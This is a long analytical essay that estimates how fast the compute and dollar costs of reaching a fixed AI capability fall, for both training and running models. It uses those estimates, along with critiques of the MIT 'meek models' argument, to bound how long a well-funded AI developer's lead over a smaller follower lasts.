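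Errors in the compute estimates are more likely to raise the estimated rate of decline than lower it. The method looks for the model that reaches a given capability with the least compute at each date, so an estimate that is much too low becomes the new minimum, while one that is much too high usually has no effect. A bad underestimate becomes more likely as the number of models grows, so the compute needed can seem to fall when nothing has changed. An early version of Scher's analysis found a 200-fold fall per year because of a couple of wrong entries.

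Test-specific training also makes later models look better than they are. The index gives a lot of weight to tasks in which a model uses software tools, and hardly anyone trained for those in 2023, so older models look weaker than they were. Epoch AI's Ho thinks test-specific training should make us only slightly more sceptical of fast progress, because models carry over some of what they learn to other tasks.

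Scher treated his own result with caution. His overall estimate for the last couple of years and the next year is 20, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. The critic thought rates of 16 to 26 were reasonable, maybe slightly high, for the cost of reaching a benchmark score, but too high for the cost of reaching a capability. The critic also agreed that 3 was too low.

### Two forecasts for September 2026

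Both of them quantified the disagreement by forecasting the least training compute a model would need to score 65 on the index by 29 September 2026. For comparison, DeepSeek's V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025, scored 65.9 after about 3.8 × 10^24 operations of training.

| | Central forecast (operations) | Implied yearly fall | 80% interval for the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher | 1.9 × 10^23 | 20 | 2 to 200 |
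| The critic | 3 × 10^23 | 13 | 4 to 63 |

The deadline has passed, but neither of them appears to have published a result. To settle it, someone would need compute estimates for the cheapest new models and their scores on the index as it stood in late 2025, since Scher expected its mix of benchmarks to change.

It would have been a weak test anyway, because the forecasts are so close together. They are more useful as a record of what a sceptic believed. A fall by a factor of 3 is outside the critic's interval, so the critic gave the older figure, or anything slower, at most about a one in ten chance. But the critic added that a forecast about scores on this index would tend to overstate real catch-up.

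Epoch AI's best guess, that methods become 10 times more efficient each year, dates from February 2026. Its *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated on 5 November 2026, gives growth rates for training compute and chips but not for software. In the February article, Epoch AI also explained why such rates look suspicious over longer periods. OpenAI's GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 are almost six years apart, so a rate of 10 times a year implies that methods became a million times more efficient between them, yet the two models' designs don't look that different. A rate of 60 times a year would imply a factor of nearly 50 billion.

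### What "algorithmic progress" contains

Part of the disagreement is about definitions. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes (2026) discusses three well-known figures, each a factor of about 3 or 4 a year: the 2024 study's estimate, a guess by Amodei, and a figure for the cost of running models. He argues that they measure three different things, so their similarity doesn't mean they confirm each other. Byrnes describes himself as far from expert, and he rewrote the review after readers corrected him.

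He sorts the progress into five kinds. He thinks changes to the core learning method, such as the design of the network, have made training less than ten times more efficient since 2018, excluding the Transformer itself, or about 30% more efficient a year. If these were the only gains, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would have to wait almost nine years to reach the same capability.

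Other improvements do count. Some inventions let models handle much longer texts, though Byrnes can't say how much compute they save. Engineers tune their software to each new type of chip and size of cluster, but these gains are limited because a chip can't be more than fully busy. Developers also have better data, from paid experts, careful filtering and the outputs of stronger models. Byrnes's last group includes training on human feedback, long reasoning, and the ability to use images and tools. He thinks these matter a great deal but doesn't see how to express them as savings.

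A commenter disagreed about the last group, because a small model that has learned to reason can match a larger one that hasn't. It is better to count that group when setting a limit on how long a lead can last, for the same reason that distilled models count.

Byrnes thinks Amodei's figure of fourfold a year, which would compound to about 16,000-fold over seven years, probably includes some double counting. Suppose a developer gets 60% of its chips' theoretical speed, then buys many more chips, and the connections between them become a bottleneck that cuts the figure to 40%. If its engineers get it back to 60%, they may call this a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, but anyone who counted the new chips at 60% has already included that gain. Another commenter collected the share of theoretical speed achieved in large training runs from 2022 to 2025, and it ranges from 38% to 55% with no clear upward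 trend.

Karpathy's copy of GPT-2 cost 600 times less to train than the original did seven years earlier. Byrnes splits this fall into factors of 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for better learning methods, 2.5 for tuning and 8 for better data, but these are guesses he chose to fit the total. Without the hardware factor, the saving is 100-fold, or 1.9-fold a year. This is far below Scher's estimate, even though both describe the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability. One possible reason is that Scher's lines run for two and a half years at most, and some for only seven months. They therefore mostly show the first savings after someone reaches a level, which may well be the easiest to make.

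Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, ran an experiment to separate the contributions of methods and data. They took a published training recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on combinations of the two. The newest data cut the cost of reaching a given score on ten fairly easy benchmarks 12-fold, and the newest recipe cut it 3.7-fold. Together they cut it about 15-fold, well short of the 44-fold that multiplying the two savings would give. The combined saving works out to a factor of only 1.57 a year.

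Patel and Han give several reasons why their rate is lower than 3. They used public recipes that may not have been the best of their year, left out the data that developers buy from experts or generate with other models, and their largest runs used 10^19 operations. For a follower, the source of a saving matters as much as its size. Anyone can download the 2025 text collection, but a leader's privately commissioned data stays with the leader unless someone leaks it or distills the model.

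### Savings that need a large training run

The small scale of those runs may matter a lot. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency that the 2024 study found between 2012 and 2023. They removed later improvements from a small modern Transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most changes gave less than a twofold gain. The individual gains multiplied to 21.7-fold over an older LSTM network, but the actual difference was 7.9-fold. Adding other people's estimates for what they didn't test brought the total to about 76-fold.

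They think most of the missing gains appear only in large runs. They point to the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM and to a correction around 2022, when developers learned to train on more data for a given number of parameters. Both benefits grow with compute. In the revised version of the study, they extrapolate to a 3,360-fold total gain for a run of 1.3 × 10^22 operations, and these two changes make up 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. For a run of 10^16 operations, the gain over the same years may be only 20-fold, less than the improvement in hardware.

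Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reports a similar pattern. Three improvements that work at any size together gave a 3.5-fold saving on a small version of GPT-2, while the Transformer gave a saving of 10-fold to 50-fold or more in large models. Multi-query attention, which saves memory, gave no gain in training the small model, although developers of large models rely on it.

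If this is right, the 2024 study's figure of 3 could be too high for our purpose. Byrnes imagines that everyone switched to the Transformer in 2018 and then invented nothing until 2025, while training runs kept growing. The statistical method would still show yearly progress, because the benefit of the switch grows with the size of the run. But a follower in 2025 trying to match a model from 2020 would need exactly as much compute as the model's developer used. The decline rate would be 1, and a follower with a fixed amount of compute would never catch up.

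Scher's method avoids this problem because he compares the compute that different models needed to reach the same score. Epoch AI also notes that capabilities improved during 2025 without much growth in training compute, so scale can't explain all of the improvement. Better data seems a more likely cause.

A follower with smaller training runs gains less from better methods. If we interpolate between the two totals that Gundlach and colleagues give, the efficiency gain over eleven years is about 2.3 times smaller for a run with a tenth of the compute. The yearly gain falls from a factor of 2.1 to 1.9, which makes little difference to a rival company. At 10^16 operations the yearly factor is 1.3, so a hobbyist gains much less from published methods than the usual figures suggest. These estimates are rough because they rely on the same long extrapolation from very small models.

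DeepSeek is a good example of a follower whose runs were smaller but big enough. Josephson points out that DeepSeek-V3's final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, while Llama 3.1-405B's took 30.8 million on slightly better chips, and that DeepSeek's most useful innovations work best at scale.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) takes the idea to an extreme. In its model, capability is training compute T multiplied by algorithm quality A until A reaches T. After that, better algorithms add nothing and capability stays at T². Suppose the leader has T = 100 and A = 25 (in arbitrary units), which gives a capability of 2,500. A follower with T = 50 can match this once A reaches 50, because 50² is 2,500. A follower with T = 10 can never get past 100 without more compute. The paper also mentions that researchers who are short of compute may get around this limit by looking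 for methods that suit small runs, as academics already do to some extent.

### From operations to dollars

The dollar cost of training to a fixed capability falls faster than the number of operations required, because hardware improves too. Epoch AI estimates that hardware performance per dollar grows 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. It grew only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

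The figure is an average over all buyers. Google, which designs its own chips and pays roughly what they cost to make, gets about two and a half times the average performance per dollar from its TPU v6e. A follower that buys from Nvidia also pays Nvidia's profit margin, so if the leader designs its own chips, the ratio of the leader's compute to the follower's can be larger than the ratio of their budgets.

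Epoch's data end in 2025, just before memory prices jumped. Matsuoka (2026) reports in *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030* that contract prices for ordinary memory chips rose by about 90% in the first quarter of 2026, and that memory now makes up 40% to 50% of the cost of the parts in an AI chip. He assumes that the cost of computing will improve by 25% a year if memory prices return to normal from 2028, and by 10% a year if the shortage lasts until 2030. In August, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Nvidia AI server prices are rising more than 15%* that Nvidia's AI server prices would rise by more than 15% in early 2027 because of memory.

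Followers that rent their chips have already paid more. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* put the rise in rental prices for Nvidia's H100 at 40%. Digital Today reports that the underlying rate for a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, so a dollar bought 28% less computing on the same chip. Short-term rental of the newer B200 cost 28% more in November 2026 than in May, according to TMTPost's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*. The rise in prices may be ending, as The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus.

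A price rise lengthens a lead only if it comes between the leader's training run and the follower's. If both train after it, both pay more and the ratio of their costs stays the same. A leader that bought its chips in 2025 has therefore gained a little time on a follower that has to buy them in 2027.

### A tenfold ratio at rates from 2 to 200

The table shows the longest possible lead, in months, over a follower with a tenth of the leader's budget. It uses Scher's central estimate of 20 and the two ends of his interval.

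| | r = 2 | r = 20 | r = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute budgets stay fixed | 40 | 9 | 5 |
| Dollar budgets stay fixed, chips improve 10% a year | 35 | 9 | 5 |
| Dollar budgets stay fixed, chips improve 49% a year | 25 | 8 | 5 |
| Both compute budgets grow fivefold a year | 12 | 6 | 4 |

With fixed compute, the interval ranges from under six months to more than three years. If both developers keep expanding at the recent pace, it narrows to between four months and a year. The memory shortage matters only if methods improve slowly. It could add ten months to the lead at r = 2, but it adds less than one month at r = 20.

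A slower fall in costs would change the lead much more than a faster one. If costs fall by a factor of 200 a year instead of Scher's central estimate of 20, the lead with fixed compute shrinks by four months. If they fall by a factor of 2 a year, it grows by 31 months. Whether the cost of reaching the 45-point level really fell by a factor of 30,000 therefore matters much less than whether costs could be falling by a factor of only 2 or 3 a year.

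## When running a model is the larger cost

A follower that can afford to train a model still has to pay to run it. Training is a one-off expense, but each task the model does takes more chip time. With enough use, running a model costs more than training it did. To include this expense, the bound needs a second decline rate, for the cost of running a model at a fixed level of capability.

### The price of a benchmark score

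Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, estimated this rate from the cost of running models on benchmarks. They took each model's lowest price from archived price lists from April 2024 to October 2025 and multiplied it by the number of tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write) the model used on the benchmark. Token prices alone would be misleading, because a reasoning model can cost less per token but more per question. An earlier Epoch AI estimate used token prices and found yearly falls of 10-fold to 1,000-fold. Epoch AI itself calls that estimate less than ideal evidence in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026).

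For each benchmark, Gundlach and colleagues fitted

ln(price) = β₀ + β₁ ln(s / (1 − s)) + β₂t,

where s is the share of questions a model gets right and t is the date in years. The price of a given score then falls each year by a factor of e^(−β₂). They dropped any model that an earlier one had already beaten on both score and price, since few buyers would choose it. The table gives the yearly factors, with 90% intervals in brackets.

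| Benchmark | All models | Open-weight models | Open-weight models, without hardware gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 5.3 (2.4 to 11.5) | 4.6 (2.2 to 9.6) | 3.2 (1.5 to 6.8) |
| Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7 (5.3 to 25.9) | 4.7 (1.9 to 11.3) | 3.3 (1.4 to 7.9) |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 4.7 (0.7 to 32) | too few models | too few models |

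Gundlach and colleagues summarise the first column as a 5-fold to 10-fold fall each year. The software figure is based on only 13 data points, and its interval is wide enough to include rising prices.

Prices can fall just because sellers accept smaller profits. Anyone with suitable chips can sell access to an open-weight model, one whose parameters the developer has published, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. The second column is therefore a better guide to technical progress. The difference is largest in mathematics, where the rate drops from 11.7 to 4.7. For the last column, Gundlach and colleagues assumed that the cost of the same computing falls by 30% a year, which leaves a factor of about 3 for better algorithms. The factor is still about 3 with Epoch AI's newer hardware figure of 49% more performance per dollar a year.

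The line between hardware and algorithms isn't sharp, though. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. So counting operations evidently misses part of what new hardware contributes.

A follower that runs its own model gains from better chips and better methods, but not from a seller's shrinking profit margin, so the second column is the right one to use, and 5 is a reasonable round number. Other evidence is broadly consistent with it. Epoch AI found that reaching about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, required 43 million tokens in April 2025 and 5 million in December with a newer model. Each token cost more, so the total cost fell only threefold, or about fivefold a year. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial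 Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) used prices up to October 2026 and found that the price of tokens from a model of fixed capability fell more slowly, by 71% a year, or 3.4-fold. Almost all of that fall came from new models. Existing models rarely got cheaper, so a follower that stays with one model misses most of the saving.

How fast the price falls also depends on the score. For models in the highest band on GPQA-Diamond, the price fell 31-fold a year, compared with only 1.7-fold for those in the lowest band. Epoch AI thinks the fall could slow, because models below some size may never be able to do general agentic work. Small distilled models also tend to do better on benchmarks than elsewhere, so the measured rate would overstate how fast the price is falling.

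### Better scores partly reflect bigger bills

Gundlach and colleagues also estimated how fast scores improved when spending stayed the same. On GPQA-Diamond, the log-odds of a correct answer, ln(s / (1 − s)), rose by 1.30 a year overall and by 0.68 a year at a fixed price per run. A score of 50% would rise to 79% after a year at the first rate and to 66% at the second. About half of the measured progress therefore coincided with higher spending per question.

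This result may not hold widely. The same adjustment removed 19% of the progress on the software benchmark and 15% on the mathematics one. It made no difference among the models that set records on GPQA-Diamond, but there were only seven of them. We also can't infer from a correlation with price what would have happened if developers had been forced to economise.

Gundlach and colleagues nonetheless found that the cost of running the record-holding model rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year across the three benchmarks. As with training, the best model gets more expensive while any fixed level of performance gets cheaper. A follower trying to match each new record therefore starts from a higher running cost each time.

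### A bound with two rates

Let T be the cost of training on the day the leader first reaches a capability, and U the cost, at that day's prices, of the amount of use the follower wants in a year. The training cost falls by a factor of a each year and the running cost by a factor of b. If the follower's budget B has to cover one training run and a year of use, it can catch up when

B = T / a^t + U / b^t.

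Unless a and b are equal, t has no simple formula, but we can find it by trying different values. Suppose training and a year's use each cost $1 billion at first, and the follower has $100 million. Let a be 16, the median from MIRI, and b be 5.

| Months after the leader | Training | A year's use | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 million | $1,000 million | $2,000 million |
| 10 | $99 million | $262 million | $361 million |
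| 18 | $16 million | $89 million | $105 million |
| 24 | $4 million | $40 million | $44 million |

The follower can afford the training run after 10 months, but it can't afford to both train and run the model until a little after 18 months. By then, running the model costs about $86 million of the $100 million. If training had been free from the start, the follower would still have waited 17 months.

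The wait depends mainly on the cost that falls more slowly, because the other cost soon becomes a small part of the total. In this example, the ratio of running cost to training cost grows by a factor of 16/5, or 3.2, each year. A follower with $10 million would wait 35 months, compared with 20 if it had to pay only for training.

Converting the training rate from operations to dollars raises it to about 24 but shortens the lead by less than half a month. The running rate, b, matters much more. The lead is 23 months if b is 3.4, as Zhang and colleagues' prices imply, and 14 months if b is 10. If b is 31, as in the top band on GPQA-Diamond, running costs fall faster than training costs, so training becomes the main constraint and the lead is 12 months.

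It is also uncertain whether training costs fall faster than running costs. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* treats the factor of about 3 for running a model as consistent with the older estimate for pre-training. If better methods make training only three times more efficient each year, its dollar cost falls about 4.5-fold a year, almost the same rate as the running cost. The example then behaves like a single $2 billion expense, and the lead lasts 23 months.

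The two-rate bound also applies to a follower that steals a model or downloads one for free. T is then zero, but the follower still needs chips to run the model, and it waits 17 months before it can afford the same amount of use. Ord concludes in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, an Oxford University technical report, that open-weight models and the theft of closed ones will matter somewhat less if developers rapidly increase the computing they use to run models for customers. The delay gives a leader with poor security some protection, but only against followers that want to use the model a lot.

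### Buying a higher score with inference

The formula treats training and use separately, but a developer can trade one for the other. A model often does better if it can reason for longer, check its work or try again. A follower with a weaker model may therefore reach the leader's score early by spending more on each task.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models from Anthropic and OpenAI roughly ten to a thousand times the usual allowance of tokens. The models could submit answers repeatedly, and in some runs they were told whether each answer was right. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software tasks by about 25%. On a set of medical questions, every model stopped improving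 within its usual allowance. AISI thinks extra inference helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code.

Ord has estimated how much more reinforcement learning it takes to match a given increase in inference. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model practises on problems and gets rewards for good answers. He used an OpenAI chart of its o1 model's scores on competition mathematics, in which a hundred times more inference raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while a hundred times more reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%. On that basis, matching 100 times more inference would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning.

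Taken literally, this implies that a follower with a tenth of the leader's reinforcement learning could reach the score at once by spending about 3.2 times as much on each task. But the year of use in the example would cost it $3.2 billion. Even with $100 million a year for running costs alone, it would need 26 months before it could afford that much use, so it would do better to wait and train a stronger model.

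Ord's exchange rate is shaky, however. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI removed the numbers from the chart's compute axes, that the chart has few data points, and that better training algorithms may have changed the slope since. The estimate also leaves out pre-training, where a poorer follower may be further behind.

Some shortfalls may be impossible to make up this way. METR (2026), an organisation that tests what AI models can do, defines a model's cost of reaching a score as the least spending that gets it there, so there is no such cost if the model can't reach the score. METR sees some reason to think that new models often reach scores that were almost out of reach for older ones at any price. McFadyen and colleagues likewise found that newer models generally gained more from large allowances, because they could solve harder tasks and solved them more reliably.

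AISI's hacking tests measure the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that a model can complete 80% of the time. One recent model managed 40-minute tasks with 2.5 million tokens and four-hour tasks with 50 million. Frontier models managed about two hours with the smaller allowance and 14 with the larger. So the weaker model could beat a frontier model limited to 2.5 million tokens by using 20 times as many, but it was still far behind when both could use 50 million.

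*Expenditure on Agents* (Cunningham, 2026) describes a similar pattern in work generally: agents can usually either do a task more cheaply than a person or not do it at all. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites evidence that agents trying to improve a piece of software more or less stop making progress once a run has cost a few thousand dollars. A follower can therefore use extra inference to close a small gap, but probably not a large one.

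### One success or a million

How much the running cost matters depends on what the follower wants the capability for. The next table repeats the example, changing only the amount of use.

| Cost of a year's use on the first day | Longest lead |
|---|---|
| $10 million | 10 months |
| $100 million | 11 months |
| $1 billion | 18 months |
| $10 billion | 34 months |

The training bound alone is accurate enough for the first two rows. Many valuable uses belong in those rows, because one success can be worth a great deal. For example, OpenAI announced in May 2026 that one of its models had disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry. A disproof has to be found only once, because anyone can read it afterward.

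The same is true of some dangerous uses. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, point out that much of the harm may become possible once a model crosses a fixed threshold, such as reliably guiding a novice through the key steps of making a weapon. A few conversations are enough to give that guidance. Even a long attack on a computer network may be cheap to run. AISI built a simulated attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. At an illustrative $5 per million, that many tokens cost $150, so it would be a mistake to assure a government that terrorists can't afford the inference.

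Such followers may not need to rent chips for long. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the performance of frontier models becomes available on consumer hardware within a year.

Other harms grow with the amount of use. Fogelson and colleagues mention the number of targets an attacker can hit and the speed of the attack. A group that can break into one company may be years away from affording attacks on ten thousand at once. Defenders who want to check all of a country's software face the same constraint. The lower rows of the table are more relevant to both groups.

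The volume a follower has to match may also keep growing. The marketplace that Zhang and colleagues studied handled 12 billion tokens a week in February 2024 and 164 trillion in October 2026, an increase of about 35-fold a year. If the follower wants to match the leader's current volume, which grows by a factor of v each year, the last term of the formula becomes U × (v/b)^t. If v is larger than b, this cost rises over time, and a follower with a fixed budget never catches up in volume. It can still match the volume the leader had when the leader first reached the capability.

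### Which task lengths are affordable

Longer tasks need more inference, so running costs could keep a follower from doing the most impressive work. Across software and hacking tasks, AISI found that the fewest tokens any model needed rose roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. Its round figures rise faster than that, with thousands of tokens for a minute's work, millions for an hour's and billions for a week's. If those figures are right, models get more expensive relative to human labour as tasks get longer.

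Costs in METR's software tests don't show this so far. When a model completes a task of the length at which it succeeds half the time, it typically costs about 3% of what a person would cost. That share hasn't risen as models have moved from tasks of a few minutes to tasks of several hours. The length of task that models can complete has doubled about every three months since 2024, even counting only successes that cost less than 1/32 of a person's pay. The trend is little different without that limit.

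These figures may make the models look cheaper than they are, because the long tasks they complete are probably the cheaper ones of that length. Ord used METR's tests to argue that the hourly cost of frontier models was rising. He divided the spending limit a model needs to show its full ability by the length of task it completes half the time. But a few expensive successes on much longer tasks can raise that limit. GPT-5 completed tasks of one to two hours at a median cost of $1.29, whereas his method would require a limit of over $10. Epoch AI adds that he compared only models that were the best available when they came out, so his trend doesn't show how quickly the same ability gets cheaper afterwards.

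If a task really costs 3% of a wage, a company can sell the work and pay for the inference out of its revenue. Its original budget then has to cover only the training, so the 10-month bound is more accurate than the 18-month one. The longer bound better fits a follower that earns no money from using its model, such as an intelligence agency or a laboratory that wants to run thousands of AI researchers on its own problems.

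But selling the work depends on the leader's prices as well as on wages. Matsuoka estimates that a company buying new chips in 2026 pays 3.2 times as much to run a model as an established one whose older chips have already paid for themselves. The established company can set a price between the two costs and profit while the newcomer loses money on every sale. In the example, a follower that pays 3.2 times the leader's running costs and has no revenue would wait 26 months. Matsuoka expects the cost ratio to fall to about 1.9 in 2027, then rise again to 3 or more as the next generation of chips pays for itself.

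## The MIT model in which small training budgets approach the best models

A person with $1,000 to spend on training a model this year will probably have about the same next year, while the largest developers multiply their budgets. In July 2025, Hans Gundlach, Jayson Lynch and Neil Thompson, researchers at MIT, argued that even this person will eventually have a model almost as good as the largest developers' models. They call such low-budget models "meek". They measure the gap in training loss, and that gap shrinks in the long run. But with the same assumptions and numbers, the largest developers' lead measured in months keeps growing.

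### Loss and scaling laws

In pre-training, a language model gives a probability to every token that could come next in a text. If it gave probability p to the token that actually came next, its loss on that token is −ln p. Its training loss is the average of these losses over a large amount of text. A loss of 2.5 corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 8%. Even a perfect model would have some loss, because writing is not fully predictable.

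A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that relates loss to training compute F:

loss = E + A × F^(−γ).

E is the part of the loss that no amount of compute can remove, and γ determines how fast the rest, called the excess loss, falls as compute grows. The MIT model uses a law of this kind from a 2022 study known as Chinchilla. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) lists the study's constants, which work out to E = 1.69, γ = 0.155 and A of about 1,075. With these values, ten times as much compute removes 30% of the excess loss, and halving the excess loss takes about 90 times as much compute.

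### Two developers who start with $1,000

In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Thompson compares two developers who each start with a $1,000 training run. The leader's spending grows 3.6-fold a year, which he gives as the historical rate, and the follower's stays at $1,000. Both can use the newest chips and algorithms. Each year, new chips do 1.4 times as much work per dollar, and new algorithms make each operation 2.8 times as effective (the 2024 estimate, usually rounded to 3). The follower's effective compute therefore grows 3.9-fold a year and the leader's 14-fold.

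At about 10^17 operations per dollar, the figure in the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *AI* (2026), a research brief on the model, both start with 10^20 operations and an excess loss of 0.86. If we put the two growth rates into the scaling law and subtract, the floor cancels out, and the difference in loss after t years is

gap = 0.86 × (0.81^t − 0.66^t).

Each year the follower's excess loss falls by 19% and the leader's falls by 34%. They start with the same amount, so at first the leader improves more and the gap widens. After a few years the leader has so little left that 34% of it is less than 19% of what the follower has left, and from then on the gap narrows.

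| Year | Leader's budget | Follower's excess loss | Leader's excess loss | Gap in loss | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3,600 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.13 | 6 months |
| 4 | $168,000 | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 23 months |
| 7 | $7.8 million | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 41 months |
| 10 | $366 million | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 58 months |
| 20 | $134 trillion | 0.01 | 0.0002 | 0.01 | 116 months |

The last row only illustrates what the formula implies, since $134 trillion is more than the world now produces in a year.

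The gap in loss peaks after 3.3 years, when the leader is spending about 72 times as much as the follower. That ratio is more useful than the number of years, because real competitors don't start with equal budgets of $1,000. If a leader already has more than 72 times the budget of a follower whose budget is fixed, the gap shrinks from the start. This may be why the MIT brief suggests that developers with huge training budgets have already had their biggest advantages. If a rival's budget stayed at a tenth of the leader's present budget, the gap would still widen for another year and a half.

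The peak moves a lot if γ changes, and published values of γ differ by more than a factor of three. Pearce and Song also give constants from Epoch AI's reanalysis of the Chinchilla data, which raise γ to 0.178. Gundlach and colleagues measured 0.093 in their small training runs. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) includes a survey of published scaling laws, in which nearly all the studies that leave out the floor find a γ of about 0.05.

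| γ | Years until the gap peaks | Leader's budget at the peak, as a multiple of the follower's |
|---|---|---|
| 0.178 | 2.9 | 41 |
| 0.155 | 3.3 | 72 |
| 0.093 | 5.6 | 1,200 |
| 0.05 | 10.3 | 560,000 |

The last row is probably the least realistic. Pearce and Song attribute the low value in an influential 2020 study partly to the missing floor, and partly to small models and an incomplete count of their parameters. But even between 0.093 and 0.155, the choice of γ can change whether today's biggest developers are past the peak. Murray's article from MIT's business school, *The rise of smaller 'meek models' could democratize AI systems*, puts the peak at roughly five years, which would require a γ of about 0.10.

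### Why the lag grows

We can get the lag from the basic bound, ln R / ln r. After s years the leader's budget is g^s times the follower's, where g is the yearly growth in the leader's spending, so the follower reaches the leader's current level after a further

L = ln(g^s) / ln r = s × ln g / ln r.

The MIT numbers are g = 3.6 and r = 1.4 × 2.8 = 3.9 in dollars, so L = 0.94s. The follower needs about 1.9 more years to match what the leader could do in year 2, and 4.7 more years to match what it could do in year 5.

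The table measures the same lag from the follower's side. In year t, the follower is where the leader was

t × ln g / (ln r + ln g)

years earlier. That comes to 5.8 months of extra lag for every year that passes. Fogelson and colleagues, a group at MIT that includes all three of the original researchers, use slightly different growth rates in a 2026 follow-up, and their follower moves along the leader's path at 0.55 times the leader's pace. It therefore falls behind by another 5.4 months each year. A follower that has to keep its old chips does worse. If the leader's compute grows fourfold a year in operations, the follower's stays fixed, and only algorithms improve (r = 2.8), the lag grows by about 7 months a year.

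The lag grows for any r as long as the leader's budget grows and the follower's doesn't. This doesn't depend on γ or on loss. If both budgets grew at the same rate, the lag would stay constant, as in the basic bound, and the gap in loss would shrink from the start.

The follower can fall further behind in time while getting closer in loss, because the gap in loss is the lag multiplied by the average speed at which the leader's loss fell during that time. In year 4 the follower is 1.9 years behind, and the leader's loss fell by about 0.10 a year over that period. In year 10 the follower is 4.8 years behind, but the leader's loss fell by less than 0.02 a year over that period. The lag grows by the same amount every year while the leader's improvement shrinks by a constant percentage, so their product eventually falls.

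The lag also keeps growing for a while after the leader stops raising its budget. Suppose the leader's spending levels off at $366 million in year 10. The follower is then 58 months behind, but it still has to make the progress the leader made in its fast years, and at a slower pace, so its lag rises to 113 months before it settles.

The MIT researchers use the term "governance window" for the period in which large organisations can do things that ordinary developers can't. Murray describes it as brief, and Lynch told him that the largest models can't be expected "to stay significantly more powerful for long". That may be true of power measured by loss. But for a regulator concerned with one specific dangerous ability, the window is the lag between the leader reaching that ability and a follower reaching it. If the follower's budget is fixed, the lag is longer the later the leader reaches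 the ability.

### From loss to useful capability

Loss doesn't directly measure how useful a model is to buyers, so the MIT researchers need a reason to think that models with similar loss are similarly useful. They begin with MMLU, a benchmark of exam-style questions on subjects from international law to religion. According to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, converting loss into benchmark scores shows the two developers starting close together, moving far apart, and then converging. But benchmark scores can't exceed 100%, so they would converge whether or not the underlying abilities did. The researchers accept that the convergence might reflect how limited the tasks are.

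Their second argument doesn't depend on the ceiling. A judge sees a stretch of real text and the probabilities that each model gave to its tokens, and has to decide which model predicts text better. The smaller the gap in loss, the more text the judge needs. For a 5% chance of error, the number of tokens an ideal judge needs is about 2.65 divided by the gap. This is 13 tokens when the gap peaks, 30 in year 10 and 215 in year 20. A person who sees only what the models write would need far more, which is why the researchers expect users to find the models increasingly hard to tell apart. But 215 tokens is only a paragraph or two, and models now write thousands of tokens in a single task, so a difference that users can't see in one reply could still determine how a long project turns out.

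They also found rapid convergence among commercial models on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard when the inference budget was fixed. The MIT brief calls these data suggestive but sparse.

The argument is narrower than its title. It assumes that both developers train models to predict the next token on the same fixed distribution of text. Reinforcement learning and synthetic data (training text written by other models) break this assumption because they also change what a model learns. The researchers say they are unsure whether their model holds in such cases. Most frontier models have used these methods since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, so the Chinchilla curve describes only part of how today's leaders improve. Two models with similar average losses can also differ greatly in one skill. Few tokens in ordinary text involve arithmetic, for instance, so a model that can't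 add may have almost the same average loss as one that can.

### Small errors and long tasks

Long tasks are the hardest case for the MIT argument. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, start from a model that gets each step of a task right with probability p. If the steps are independent and any mistake is fatal, it finishes H steps with probability p^H. The longest task that it completes with probability s is therefore

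H = ln s / ln p.

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing 69 steps without an error, while one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time has an even chance of completing 693. Their scores on a benchmark of single steps would differ by only 0.9 percentage points.

We can apply this to the MIT model by assuming, as Fogelson and colleagues do, that a model's error rate is roughly proportional to its excess loss. How much longer the leader's tasks can be than the follower's then depends on the ratio of their excess losses, not the difference. The ratio grows even as the difference shrinks, so the leader can do tasks 1.2 times as long as the follower's in year 1, 2.2 times as long in year 4, 7 times as long in year 10 and 53 times as long in year 20.

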